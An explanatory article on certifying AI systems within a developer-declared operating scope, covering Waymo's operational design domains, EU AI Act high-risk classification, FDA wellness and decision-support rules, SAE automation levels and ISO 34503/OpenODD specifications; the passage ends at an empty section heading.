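# Certifying AI systems within an operating scope declared by the developer

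## What it means to certify a system within a declared scope

Regulators and independent assessors usually certify an AI system only for the uses and conditions that its developer has named in advance, which make up the system's declared scope. For a self-driving car, the scope is a set of roads, speeds, weather and hours. For medical software, it is a disease, a group of patients and a setting. For many other AI products, it is a purpose that the developer states in the instructions and sales material. Aviation authorities and drug regulators worked this way long before machine learning. Limiting the scope makes testing feasible, because nobody can test a system for everything, but it leaves any use or condition outside the scope uncertified.

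On 20 August 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority allowed three companies, including Alphabet's Waymo, to carry paying passengers in driverless cars. The approval covers only Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and only the operational design domain (ODD) that the Authority approved for each company (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). An ODD is the declared scope of a driving system, meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather, times and traffic in which its developer designed it to work. Waymo may run up to 1,000 cars in the first twelve months and must return to the Authority before changing its ODD, geographic boundary or operating parameters. *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026) reports that service began in September, at first around the city's main strip.

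The Authority has in effect accepted the claim that the risk is acceptable if Waymo runs these cars in Clark County under the approved conditions. The claim doesn't cover the same car in Reno, even if the car would drive well there. "Acceptable" means that the certifier tolerates some rate of harm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that all safety claims are conditional to some degree, in that they hold only for the context in which the system will operate.

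### What a certifier has to establish

A certifier who accepts such a claim needs to know whether the developer has described the scope precisely enough for someone to test it, whether the system is safe throughout that scope, and whether the system will be used only within it. Waymo's record in California is relevant to all three questions.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) declares a broad scope. It covers all types of road, including freeways, at all speed limits, at all hours and in all rain and fog, within an area marked on a map. It rules out driverless operation only when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. Most of this is easy to check, such as whether a street is on the map, but "widespread" is harder to judge. Other companies' declarations have been looser still. The California Department of Motor Vehicles has approved one from the delivery-robot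 company Nuro that covers "light to moderate fog". Two engineers could test in quite different fogs and both report that they had covered the declaration. A minimum visibility in metres would remove this ambiguity. But no declaration can be precise about everything, because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes, nobody can list every conceivable driving situation.

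Waymo declared freeways within its operating scope without saying whether construction zones were included, so on a plain reading they were. In November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). After similar incursions in May, Waymo had recalled up to 3,871 driving systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration acknowledged that recall in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). After the November order, Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its US markets (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

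Waymo's declared scope included all rain, but according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road without stopping. A system can have a good average record across its scope and still be dangerous in one part of it, so the certifier has to assess safety *throughout* the scope.

Whether use stays inside the scope depends on who controls the system. A robotaxi company can ensure this comparatively easily, because it dispatches the cars itself and can program them to avoid certain streets. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* builds on this control. It requires a manufacturer to certify that it designed its cars to be incapable of driving themselves outside their operational design domain, and to describe how they react if conditions change around them. Waymo says its car can bring itself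 to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by stopping somewhere safe. A company that sells an X-ray program for adult patients has no comparable control over a hospital that runs it on a child.

### The arithmetic of field risk

One line of arithmetic connects these questions. Take risk to be the probability of harm per unit of use, whether the unit is a mile, a scan or a query. Let q be the share of use that falls outside the declared scope, r_in the risk inside the scope and r_out the risk outside it. The risk that the public actually bears is then

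$$r_{\text{field}} = (1-q)\,r_{\text{in}} + q\,r_{\text{out}}$$

Testing within the scope can put an upper bound on r_in. It cannot bound q, which depends on users and the controls around them, and it does not measure r_out. If all a certifier knows about r_out is that a probability cannot exceed 1, the most it can promise is that r_field is at most (1 − q)·r_in + q. This bound never falls below q, however much the developer tests within the scope. To promise more, the certifier needs evidence either that use outside the scope is rare or about what happens when the system is used that way.

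Even r_in depends on more than the system itself. It is an average over the mix of conditions the system meets, so it can change when a fleet starts to drive more at night, even if the software stays the same. It also depends on where the developer draws the boundary. If Waymo had excluded construction zones from its declaration, the incursions on Route 101 would have counted under q·r_out and r_in would have been lower, but the road workers would have been in the same danger. Moving the boundary lowers r_field only if it changes what the system does, for example by making the cars turn away from roadworks.

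### Three kinds of declaration

Driving systems have the most physically defined scopes. An operational design domain (ODD) consists largely of conditions that can be checked with a car's sensors, a map or a weather service, and standards bodies have drawn up taxonomies of these conditions. The developer is often also the operator, at least for robotaxis. Having measurable conditions and a developer who runs the system makes it easier to test the system against its ODD and keep it within those limits.

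For medical devices, the declaration is the indications for use, which state the condition, patients and setting for which a regulator authorises the device. A program might be authorised to flag suspected bleeding in the head scans of adults in emergency departments. A doctor who runs it on a child's scan is using it off-label, meaning outside its indications. In the United States, the indications restrict what the manufacturer may claim and promote far more than they restrict what a doctor may do, so the manufacturer has little control over q.

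Developers of other AI systems declare scope in ordinary prose. The European Union's AI Act relies on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use intended by its provider (the party that develops the system and puts it on the market). The instructions, technical documents, sales material and provider's own statements all help define that purpose, so a careless advertisement can widen the scope. Developers of general models also publish model cards, short documents that list intended and excluded uses. Such texts describe purposes more than operating conditions, and purposes are harder to sample than driving conditions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that the risks of general models were intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope because the models had too many applications. She proposed borrowing the ODD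 from driving and assessing each intended application separately.

### The levels of driving automation

Discussions of driving systems rely on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society, that ranks systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how they divide the work between human and machine.

| Level | Who drives | Who takes over when the system reaches its limits | Limited scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
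| 0 | The human; the car may warn or briefly intervene | The human | Not applicable |
| 1 | The human, with help in steering or in speed | The human, who supervises throughout | Yes |
| 2 | The human, with help in both steering and speed | The human, who supervises throughout | Yes |
| 3 | The system | A human in the car, when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | The system | The system itself | Yes |
| 5 | The system | The system itself | No: anywhere a human could reasonably drive |

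From Level 3 up, the system takes on the whole driving task, so the California DMV counts only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters just as much for certification, because it determines who must respond when a trip goes outside the declared scope. A Level 3 car may hand control to a person who was reading a moment ago, while a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop on its own.

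A car's automation level does not measure how well it drives or how much it can do. A shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace with nobody aboard can be Level 4, while a car that handles most of a cross-country trip while a driver supervises is Level 2. A level therefore means little without the operational design domain (ODD).

### Who does the certifying

"Certification" covers three arrangements that differ in who vouches for the claim. In self-certification, the developer vouches for it. Car makers in the United States, for example, certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. In third-party assessment, an independent body examines the evidence. The developer normally chooses and pays the assessor. European medical devices above the lowest risk class generally go to a notified body, usually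 a private organisation that a government has designated to assess them. In approval by an authority, the state decides before the product reaches the market, as in European type approval of vehicles and the US Food and Drug Administration's authorisation of higher-risk medical devices.

Real regimes mix self-certification with outside approval. In California, the manufacturer names the operational design domain (ODD), and for an ordinary car it must have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout that domain before it first applies. It describes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It then certifies that its own tests have satisfied it that the vehicles are "safe for deployment". The California DMV may consult outside experts on the safety case before granting or refusing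 the permit. That the manufacturer certifies safety, even though the state issues the permit, matters when something goes wrong and affects how much independent evidence supports r_in.

### The older model, and why learned systems strain it

The idea of certifying a system within a declared scope comes from aviation, where an authority issues a type certificate for one particular aircraft design. The certificate comes with operating limitations, such as maximum speeds and weights, altitudes, and whether the aircraft may fly at night or into icing. The pilot must keep to them. Khlaaf observes that no authority certifies a generic aircraft for every kind of flying, and she sees no reason to begin AI assurance with an equivalent task.

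Aircraft operating limitations work well because engineers write them in terms of the variables that cause failures. The load on a wing, for example, depends on speed, weight and how hard the aircraft turns. Test pilots can fly at combinations of the limits, and physics gives engineers good grounds to infer what happens within them. Drug labels, which state the condition, the dose and the patients who should not take the medicine, have weaker theory behind them. Regulators make up for this with trials on people who resemble the patients on the label, from which they infer an average effect.

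Engineers have much less to reason from with a learned system. Khlaaf writes that its designers decide how it learns, but not what it learns. People describe conditions in words like "daylight", "adult" or "three miles from the runway", but the features a neural network depends on may not correspond to any of them.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to compare monitoring methods, in which the team trained a detector to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The declared scope required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position and attitude within a defined landing cone. The team trained the detector only on images from inside the cone, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had never seen. It failed a strict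 accuracy standard on about 20% of them. The results imply an error rate of roughly 20% inside the cone and 22% outside it, so the boundary hardly separated good performance from bad. This comparison covers only position and attitude, the conditions the team could check, and a fuller test of the scope might have shown a larger difference.

Dario and colleagues then added random noise, of the kind a faulty camera might produce, to the same images. The aircraft's position did not change, and the declaration contained no limit on camera noise. The error rate rose to 32% at the mildest noise level and 82% at the strongest.

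A medical classifier's accuracy can depend on a hidden variable that no doctor would notice. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained classifiers for three lung findings on X-rays from one Stanford collection and tested them on that collection and three others. They grouped the test images by frequency profile, roughly the balance between fine detail and broad shading, without regard to patient or diagnosis. Accuracy varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and diseased images, at times nearly twice as much. The classifiers were usually less accurate on images with unusual profiles, though in a few cases they were more accurate. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the pattern. Some of the variation may reflect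 differences between hospitals, since this comparison pooled all four collections, but accuracy also varied within individual collections.

Indications for use that name adults, chest X-rays and a disease would leave out this variable. This weakens the case for the aviation practice of testing the corners of the scope and inferring the middle, because a learned system can fail in the middle for reasons that the declaration does not mention. It also makes enforcing the boundary less useful. In the runway experiment, a monitor that rejected every image from outside the landing cone caught fewer than a quarter of the detector's errors. It also rejected images that the detector had read correctly, and these made up 16% of the whole test set.

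## How the declared purpose decides which rules apply

The wording of a system's declared scope often determines which rules the developer must follow, or whether any apply, before anyone tests the system against that scope. A company can sell much the same software as a medical device or a fitness aid, or as a hiring tool or a writing assistant, and its duties change with the description. Regulators therefore consider more than the developer's own description, though how much more varies between them.

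### The classification test in the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Article 3(12), as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. An example would be a recruiter feeding CVs to an assistant sold only for drafting letters.

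Under Article 6, an AI system can then be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment narrowed this category. A system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation, no longer counts as a safety component. But if its failure would endanger health and safety, it still counts as one, however the provider describes it.

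Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and biometrics. The list is exhaustive, and a small difference in purpose can determine whether a system is on it. For example, a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph is not on the list. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, even with the same camera, it is performing remote biometric identification, which is listed.

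A provider whose system falls within an Annex III use can still escape through Article 6(3), which lawyers call the filter. It applies if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a human properly reviews it;
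- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. The provider judges for itself whether the filter applies. Before selling the system, it must document this assessment and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see the assessment.

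Once a system is high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to test it against metrics and thresholds, fixed in advance, that suit the intended purpose the provider declared. Under Article 10, the training and test data must be sufficiently representative for that purpose. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers (the organisations that use the system under their own authority) instructions that state the purpose, the accuracy they can expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, in which the system may create risks.

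Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use, but only for high-risk systems. If a provider validly excludes every high-risk use of its chatbot, Article 9 does not require it to evaluate the risks of recruiters using the chatbot to screen applicants, even if that use is predictable. In the field-risk formula, the exclusion moves hiring into the term q·r_out, and the provider does not have to estimate either factor. How much foreseeable misuse providers can leave unevaluated therefore depends on what counts as a valid exclusion.

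### When a provider's exclusion fails

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, because the provider has in effect declared those uses too. This would apply especially where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

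A provider cannot rely on a prohibition in its terms of service if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote the prohibited use. It must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials, including contracts and usage policies, which the definition in Article 3(12) does not name.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper argues instead that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense, because the user chooses the specific use. On this view, an employer that turns a general assistant into a hiring tool may take on the provider's obligations.

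That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended *by the provider*. Article 25 supports the argument better, since a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can acquire the provider's duties. But a use changes the system's purpose only if the purpose didn't already include it. If the provider recommends the system for hiring on its website, an employer who uses it for hiring hasn't changed its purpose. DLA Piper acknowledges that the draft creates something close to a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and that the standard for rebutting it may be high. Many providers advertise their tools for human resources, recruitment or public-sector decisions.

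The draft also strains the Act's own vocabulary. The European Commission states that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it treats foreseeability as a reason to bring a use inside the intended purpose. The two statements are compatible only if a foreseeable use counts as misuse when the provider has clearly and consistently ruled it out, and as part of the intended purpose otherwise. Capability alone is still not supposed to make a system high-risk. In a footnote on employment, the Commission accepts that a tool for evaluating tenders doesn't become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a bid from a self-employed person.

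Business groups object that the approach would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). They have a point about products that really are general. A company selling a text assistant for "any task" may never have thought about credit scoring or asylum claims, and it would now have to go through Annex III and write an exclusion for each use it doesn't want to support. But the alternative would let a provider earn revenue by advertising a use while leaving its customers with the legal duties. Requiring sales pages and contracts to agree with each other seems modest compared with either problem.

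The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July but had not adopted the final guidelines by early December 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* that the Commission intends to adopt them by the end of the year, while the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

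Providers also have more time than the original Act gave them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It changed the dates on which the high-risk rules start to apply:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
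| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to the European standards bodies, which missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance. The bodies published one of these standards in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

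Suppose a company sells a general chatbot. Its website shows a recruiter uploading 200 CVs, asking for the five best candidates and getting a ranked list, but its terms of service forbid customers from using it for employment decisions. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out the questions to ask, in order, when classifying such a system.

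The chatbot is an AI system because it infers from its input how to generate an output. Its intended purpose includes ranking applicants, because sales material counts as evidence of purpose and the demonstration promotes the use that the terms forbid. The Annex I route doesn't apply, as the chatbot is neither a safety component nor a product under the laws listed there. Annex III applies because point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that evaluate candidates. The European Commission gives a tool that produces a "top 5" list as an example.

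The chatbot doesn't meet any of the filter's conditions. Ranking people involves judging their merit, so it isn't a narrow procedural task. The chatbot has no finished human work to improve and no past decisions to compare. The ranking isn't merely preparatory, because it evaluates each individual case. Even if the chatbot met one of these conditions, the filter wouldn't apply, because the chatbot profiles people by using personal data to assess how well they are likely to do a job.

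The chatbot is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The European Commission's position is that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and the Act itself requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Splitting the work between modules that separately extract skills, score them and sort the scores would not change this either, because the provider must assess the combined system. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

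The result would be different for other uses in the same office. These examples all come from the draft guidelines, and a capable chatbot could do every one of them:

| Purpose the provider declares | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Rank candidates for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Decide which qualifications a job needs and write the description | High-risk |
| Write a description from qualifications the recruiter has chosen | Listed use, but exempt under the filter |
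| Organise the contents of CVs in a searchable database | Listed use, but exempt under the filter |
| Advise a candidate on tailoring a CV to a vacancy | Not a listed use |

The company's chatbot would stay in the high-risk class if the company deleted the recruitment page but the rest of the site still offered help with "any business task". To take the chatbot out of that class, the company would have to exclude recruitment in its advertising, instructions and demonstrations as well as in its contract. DLA Piper's argument would be strongest if an employer then used the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, because the employer really would have given the system a new purpose.

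### Wellness products and decision support in the United States

Similarly, under American law, a product is a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertising and the circumstances in which the maker sells the product. The device rules usually don't cover a sleep tracker sold to help people feel rested, but they do cover the same tracker if it is sold to detect sleep apnoea.

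In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided that the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also has a policy on general wellness products, which covers hardware as well as software. If a product is for wellness use only and poses little risk, the agency doesn't examine whether it complies with the device rules.

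The same Act excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work from medical information of the kind found in patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional rather than advise the patient directly. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A program that flags bleeding in head scans does not qualify, however clearly it shows the basis for its results, because it analyses images.

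The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it offered one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Developers found this awkward because sometimes only one recommendation is sensible. When the agency revised the guidance in January 2026, it said it would not enforce the device rules in such cases if the software met the other conditions.

A human reviewer therefore has a different legal effect in the EU than in the United States. In the EU, a ranking tool stays in the high-risk class even if a recruiter makes the final decision. In the United States, a recommendation tool may fall outside device regulation if a doctor can check its reasoning. That condition concerns only whether the doctor is able to check, so it may be met even when a busy doctor accepts the recommendation without reading the explanation.

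### The dispute over Whoop's blood-pressure feature

Whoop makes a fitness wristband. In May 2025 it introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which estimated the wearer's systolic and diastolic pressure from readings taken during sleep, after the wearer had calibrated it with an ordinary cuff. Whoop presented this as a wellness feature and had not sought FDA authorisation for it, although it had obtained clearance for a separate feature that records an electrocardiogram.

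The FDA sent Whoop a warning letter on 14 July 2025. It argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so calling the feature "wellness" did not change its purpose. It also denied that the risk was low, because someone with dangerously high blood pressure might see a reassuring number and put off treatment. Whoop replied that blood pressure was no different from heart rate variability or breathing rate, which doctors also use and which wristbands had reported for years without objection from the FDA.

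The disagreement was about whether a measurement can have a medical purpose regardless of what the seller writes about it. The FDA's position had the advantage that sellers could not get around it with a disclaimer. But it was hard to apply consistently, because nearly every number a wristband produces means something to a doctor.

Whoop kept the feature on sale, and in January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance to let a non-invasive product estimate blood pressure, among other measurements, and still count as a general wellness product. To qualify, the maker must intend the estimate solely for wellness use. It may not present the product as a substitute for an authorised device or prompt the user towards specific medical treatment. If the product shows values like those that doctors use, the maker must have validated them.

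This was close to what Whoop had argued for. It also made the test depend less on what the product measures and more on the maker's claims and the design of the output, which gives companies more control over whether their product counts as a medical device. The agency's worry about false reassurance applies just as much to a wellness reading as to a medical one, because a wearer with untreated hypertension will read the number the same way whether or not the product is legally a device. Validation should make falsely reassuring readings rarer.

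### "Driver assistance" as a regulatory boundary

California requires permits to test or deploy automated driving systems only at Level 3 and above, so a Level 2 system doesn't need one, however much of the driving it does. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions on city streets, but Tesla classifies it as Level 2 because the company requires a human driver to watch the road and stay ready to take over. Tesla can therefore sell it to Californians without meeting the permit conditions that apply to Waymo.

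Under SAE's standard, a driving system's level depends heavily on what the manufacturer declares. The level reflects the manufacturer's design intent, including the role it gives the human, and isn't measured in a test. This works well enough for a lane-keeping aid that plainly cannot drive alone, but less well for a system that can complete whole trips, because whether that system is Level 2 or an unfinished Level 4 depends on the company's plans. SAE treats a prototype Level 4 system as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel to catch its mistakes, though to an onlooker that driver would look much the same as a Tesla owner supervising the car.

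Tesla has not always described those plans consistently. In letters to the California DMV in 2020 and 2021, its lawyers described the city-streets feature as Level 2 and said they expected the final release to stay at that level. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, the chief executive, was telling the public that full autonomy was close. According to a DMV memo of March 2021, a Tesla engineer told officials that Musk's claims did not match engineering reality. In January 2022 the department told a state senator that it was reconsidering whether the feature fell outside its rules, citing videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. It did not go on to require an autonomous-vehicle permit for the feature, but it separately pursued Tesla over its marketing.

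If California applied the Commission's draft approach to cars, Musk's public statements would count as evidence of purpose, along with the lawyers' letters and the owner's manual. California's permit rules instead depend on whether the system needs a human to monitor it. There is a reasonable case for this, since a supervising driver can prevent crashes and the state would gain little by demanding a driverless permit for a car that cannot safely drive itself. But that case holds only if the supervision works. As a system improves, its driver has less to do and more reason to look away, so a Level 2 label may describe the driver's duties accurately even when the driver is not paying attention.

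A car with this label is still subject to some regulation. NHTSA can investigate defects in cars already sold, at any level of automation, and it requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. In October 2025 it opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered opposing lanes.

The same boundary applies to paid rides. In July 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers around the San Francisco Bay Area in cars that used Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with an employee in the driver's seat. It operated under a charter permit, the kind limousine companies hold. Tesla would need driverless permits from the state to run the same service with that seat empty.

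## Writing the operating conditions of a driving system

A company whose car counts as an automated driving system has to write down where and when the car may drive itself. Engineers base tests on this document, an authority relies on it when approving the car, and an operator may consult it before sending out the fleet in fog. James (2023), in *Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles' approach to ODD definition*, interviewed Andreas Richter, who managed this work at the company. Richter said that often only humans could read the document, and that converting it for machines could lose information, so an approval body might understand the car's abilities differently from how its developers had implemented them.

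### The ISO 34503 vocabulary

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a common vocabulary for operational design domains in August 2023, under the number ISO 34503. The standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts operating conditions into three groups:

- **Scenery elements** stay in one place. They include zones, roads, lanes, junctions, signs, the road surface and temporary structures. A drawbridge belongs here because its location doesn't change when it opens.
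- **Environmental conditions** include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and data connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other traffic and the car itself.

Each group is divided into attributes, such as rainfall or lane markings, and the writer must give an objective measure for every attribute used. If a car can handle only light rain, for example, its ODD should specify rainfall of less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. The word "rain" alone would cover any amount, because under the standard a developer who names a broad attribute also declares everything listed under it. Similarly, a developer who draws a zone on a map declares everything inside it except what the text explicitly excludes.

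Some limits depend on others. ISO describes a car that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A plain list of ranges can't express this. If the list allows rain and speeds up to 70 km/h, it allows 70 km/h in the rain, and if it caps the speed at 40 km/h, that cap also applies in dry weather. The developer has to link particular values, in this case "no rain" with 70 km/h and "rain" with 40 km/h. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from a department of the University of Warwick, would make this explicit in UN guidance on automated driving.

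### Rewriting "city streets in good weather"

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis on "city streets in good weather". The table turns that phrase into ten testable attributes. The figures are invented for illustration, except the limit on light rain, which comes from ISO's example.

| Group | Attribute | Limit | What the first wording left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | Inside a boundary given in map coordinates | Which city, and whether its suburbs count |
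| Scenery | Road type | Speed limit of 50 km/h or less | Whether an urban motorway is a street |
| Scenery | Roadworks | None within 200 m ahead on the route | Whether a street under repair still counts |
| Scenery | Water on the road | No deeper than 2 cm | Floods that remain after the rain stops |
| Environment | Rainfall | Less than 2.5 mm/h | Whether drizzle is good weather |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 200 m | Fog, smoke and dust |
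| Environment | Air temperature | At least 4 °C | Ice on a clear morning |
| Environment | Light on the road | At least 5 lux | Whether the car may drive at night |
| Dynamic | Pedestrians | At most 50 within 50 m of the car | Markets, parades and football crowds |
| Dynamic | The car's own speed | At most 50 km/h in the dry, 30 km/h in rain | Whether the car must slow down in drizzle |

Two engineers testing the car in rain will now use the same conditions, provided they measure rainfall the same way. An airport gauge may read zero while a shower soaks one district, and an hourly average can hide a five-minute downpour. The company should therefore state where and over what period it measures rainfall. ISO allows time limits, such as tolerating heavy rain for up to two minutes. *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, a guide to the ISO standard from the British standards body BSI, covers how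 to describe rain and wind over space and time.

The car also has to detect whether it is inside its ODD, and the standard requires developers to account for this when they define the attributes. The limit on standing water is a poor one because a camera can hardly judge how deep a puddle is. The company might instead exclude any water that hides the lane markings, although the car would then also avoid some harmless puddles.

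### Permissive and restrictive defaults

The table doesn't include wind, although ISO's vocabulary does. Whether the car may drive in a gale depends on the default the developer chose. A permissive ODD allows any condition it doesn't list, so the car may drive in the gale. Under a restrictive ODD, which allows only the conditions it lists, the developer would have to add a range of wind speeds before the car could drive at all.

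ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, illustrates the difference in a concept paper with a blank ODD. In permissive mode, a blank ODD allows every condition in the vocabulary, while in restrictive mode it allows none. ASAM points out that the permissive version would even allow lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

The restrictive default has a clear advantage for certification because any condition the developer forgets is excluded rather than permitted by accident. But it takes more work, since the developer must decide on every entry in the vocabulary. ASAM proposed a mixture, with explicit inclusions, exclusions and exceptions.

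### Files a computer can check

ASAM turned the concept into a standard called OpenODD, whose first version it released in April 2025. According to ASAM (2025), a developer can write the same ODD as a spreadsheet, in the language that engineers use for test scenarios, or in YAML, a text format that uses indentation to show structure. Software can translate between the formats, which should reduce the loss of information that worried Richter. In a simplified YAML style, the speed rule from the table might look like this:

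```yaml
dry_driving:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rainfall: = 0 mm/h
    own_speed: <= 50 km/h
light_rain_driving:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    rainfall: > 0 mm/h and < 2.5 mm/h
    own_speed: <= 30 km/h
```

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that converts files of this kind, in a format close to OpenODD, into logical formulas. It passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true at once. Their main example is a parking assistant with this ODD:

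$$(\text{length} > 12\,\text{m} \land \text{curve}) \land \neg\big[(\text{puddle} \lor \text{snow}) \land (\text{shoulder} \lor \text{own lane})\big]$$

The ODD requires the parking space to be longer than 12 metres and on a curve. The space must not combine a bad surface (a puddle or snow) with a bad location (on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane). The team then described a snow-covered 13-metre space on a curve and on the shoulder. The solver found that this situation and the ODD could not both hold, so the car was outside its ODD. The team also ran the tool on up to 5,000 situations and on an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

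The formula is exact, but it may not match what a safety engineer would want. A snow-covered space away from the shoulder and the lane is inside the ODD, because the formula excludes a space only if both its surface and its location are bad. An icy space on the shoulder is also inside, because the file lists only puddles and snow as bad surfaces. If a sensor failed and the description omitted the surface, the solver could fill in a harmless one and find no conflict. A more cautious check would test whether any possible surface would put the car outside the ODD.

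### Declared, intended and current conditions

The conditions a car meets may differ from those in its ODD. ISO uses "target operational domain" for the conditions where the car is meant to be deployed, and "current operational domain" for the conditions around it at a given moment. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) argues that the lack of a standard term for real operating conditions had led to a confusing variety of terms.

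Suppose the robotaxi company deploys its cars in a city where summer storms bring 20 mm/h of rain. The storms are part of the target domain but outside the ODD. On a dry morning, current conditions may be inside the ODD. When rain reaches 6 mm/h that afternoon, conditions are outside it, and each car must come to a safe stop unless the operator has already called it back.

The share of driving that falls outside the ODD (q in the field-risk formula) depends partly on the target domain. The same car with the same declaration would drive in heavy rain far less often in a desert city. A certifier therefore also needs a description of the target domain.

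The ISO standard describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD but also describes the ODD as generally containing the target domain, which is not quite consistent. A city that buys a robotaxi service would prefer an ODD that covers everything on its streets. Weather alone will often prevent that, so the standard calls for a fallback manoeuvre when the car leaves its ODD.

None of these domains describes how other road users behave. An ODD can include cyclists, but a cyclist who runs a red light belongs in a test scenario. WMG proposed a second correction to the UN guidance, arguing that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

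### Who chooses the limits

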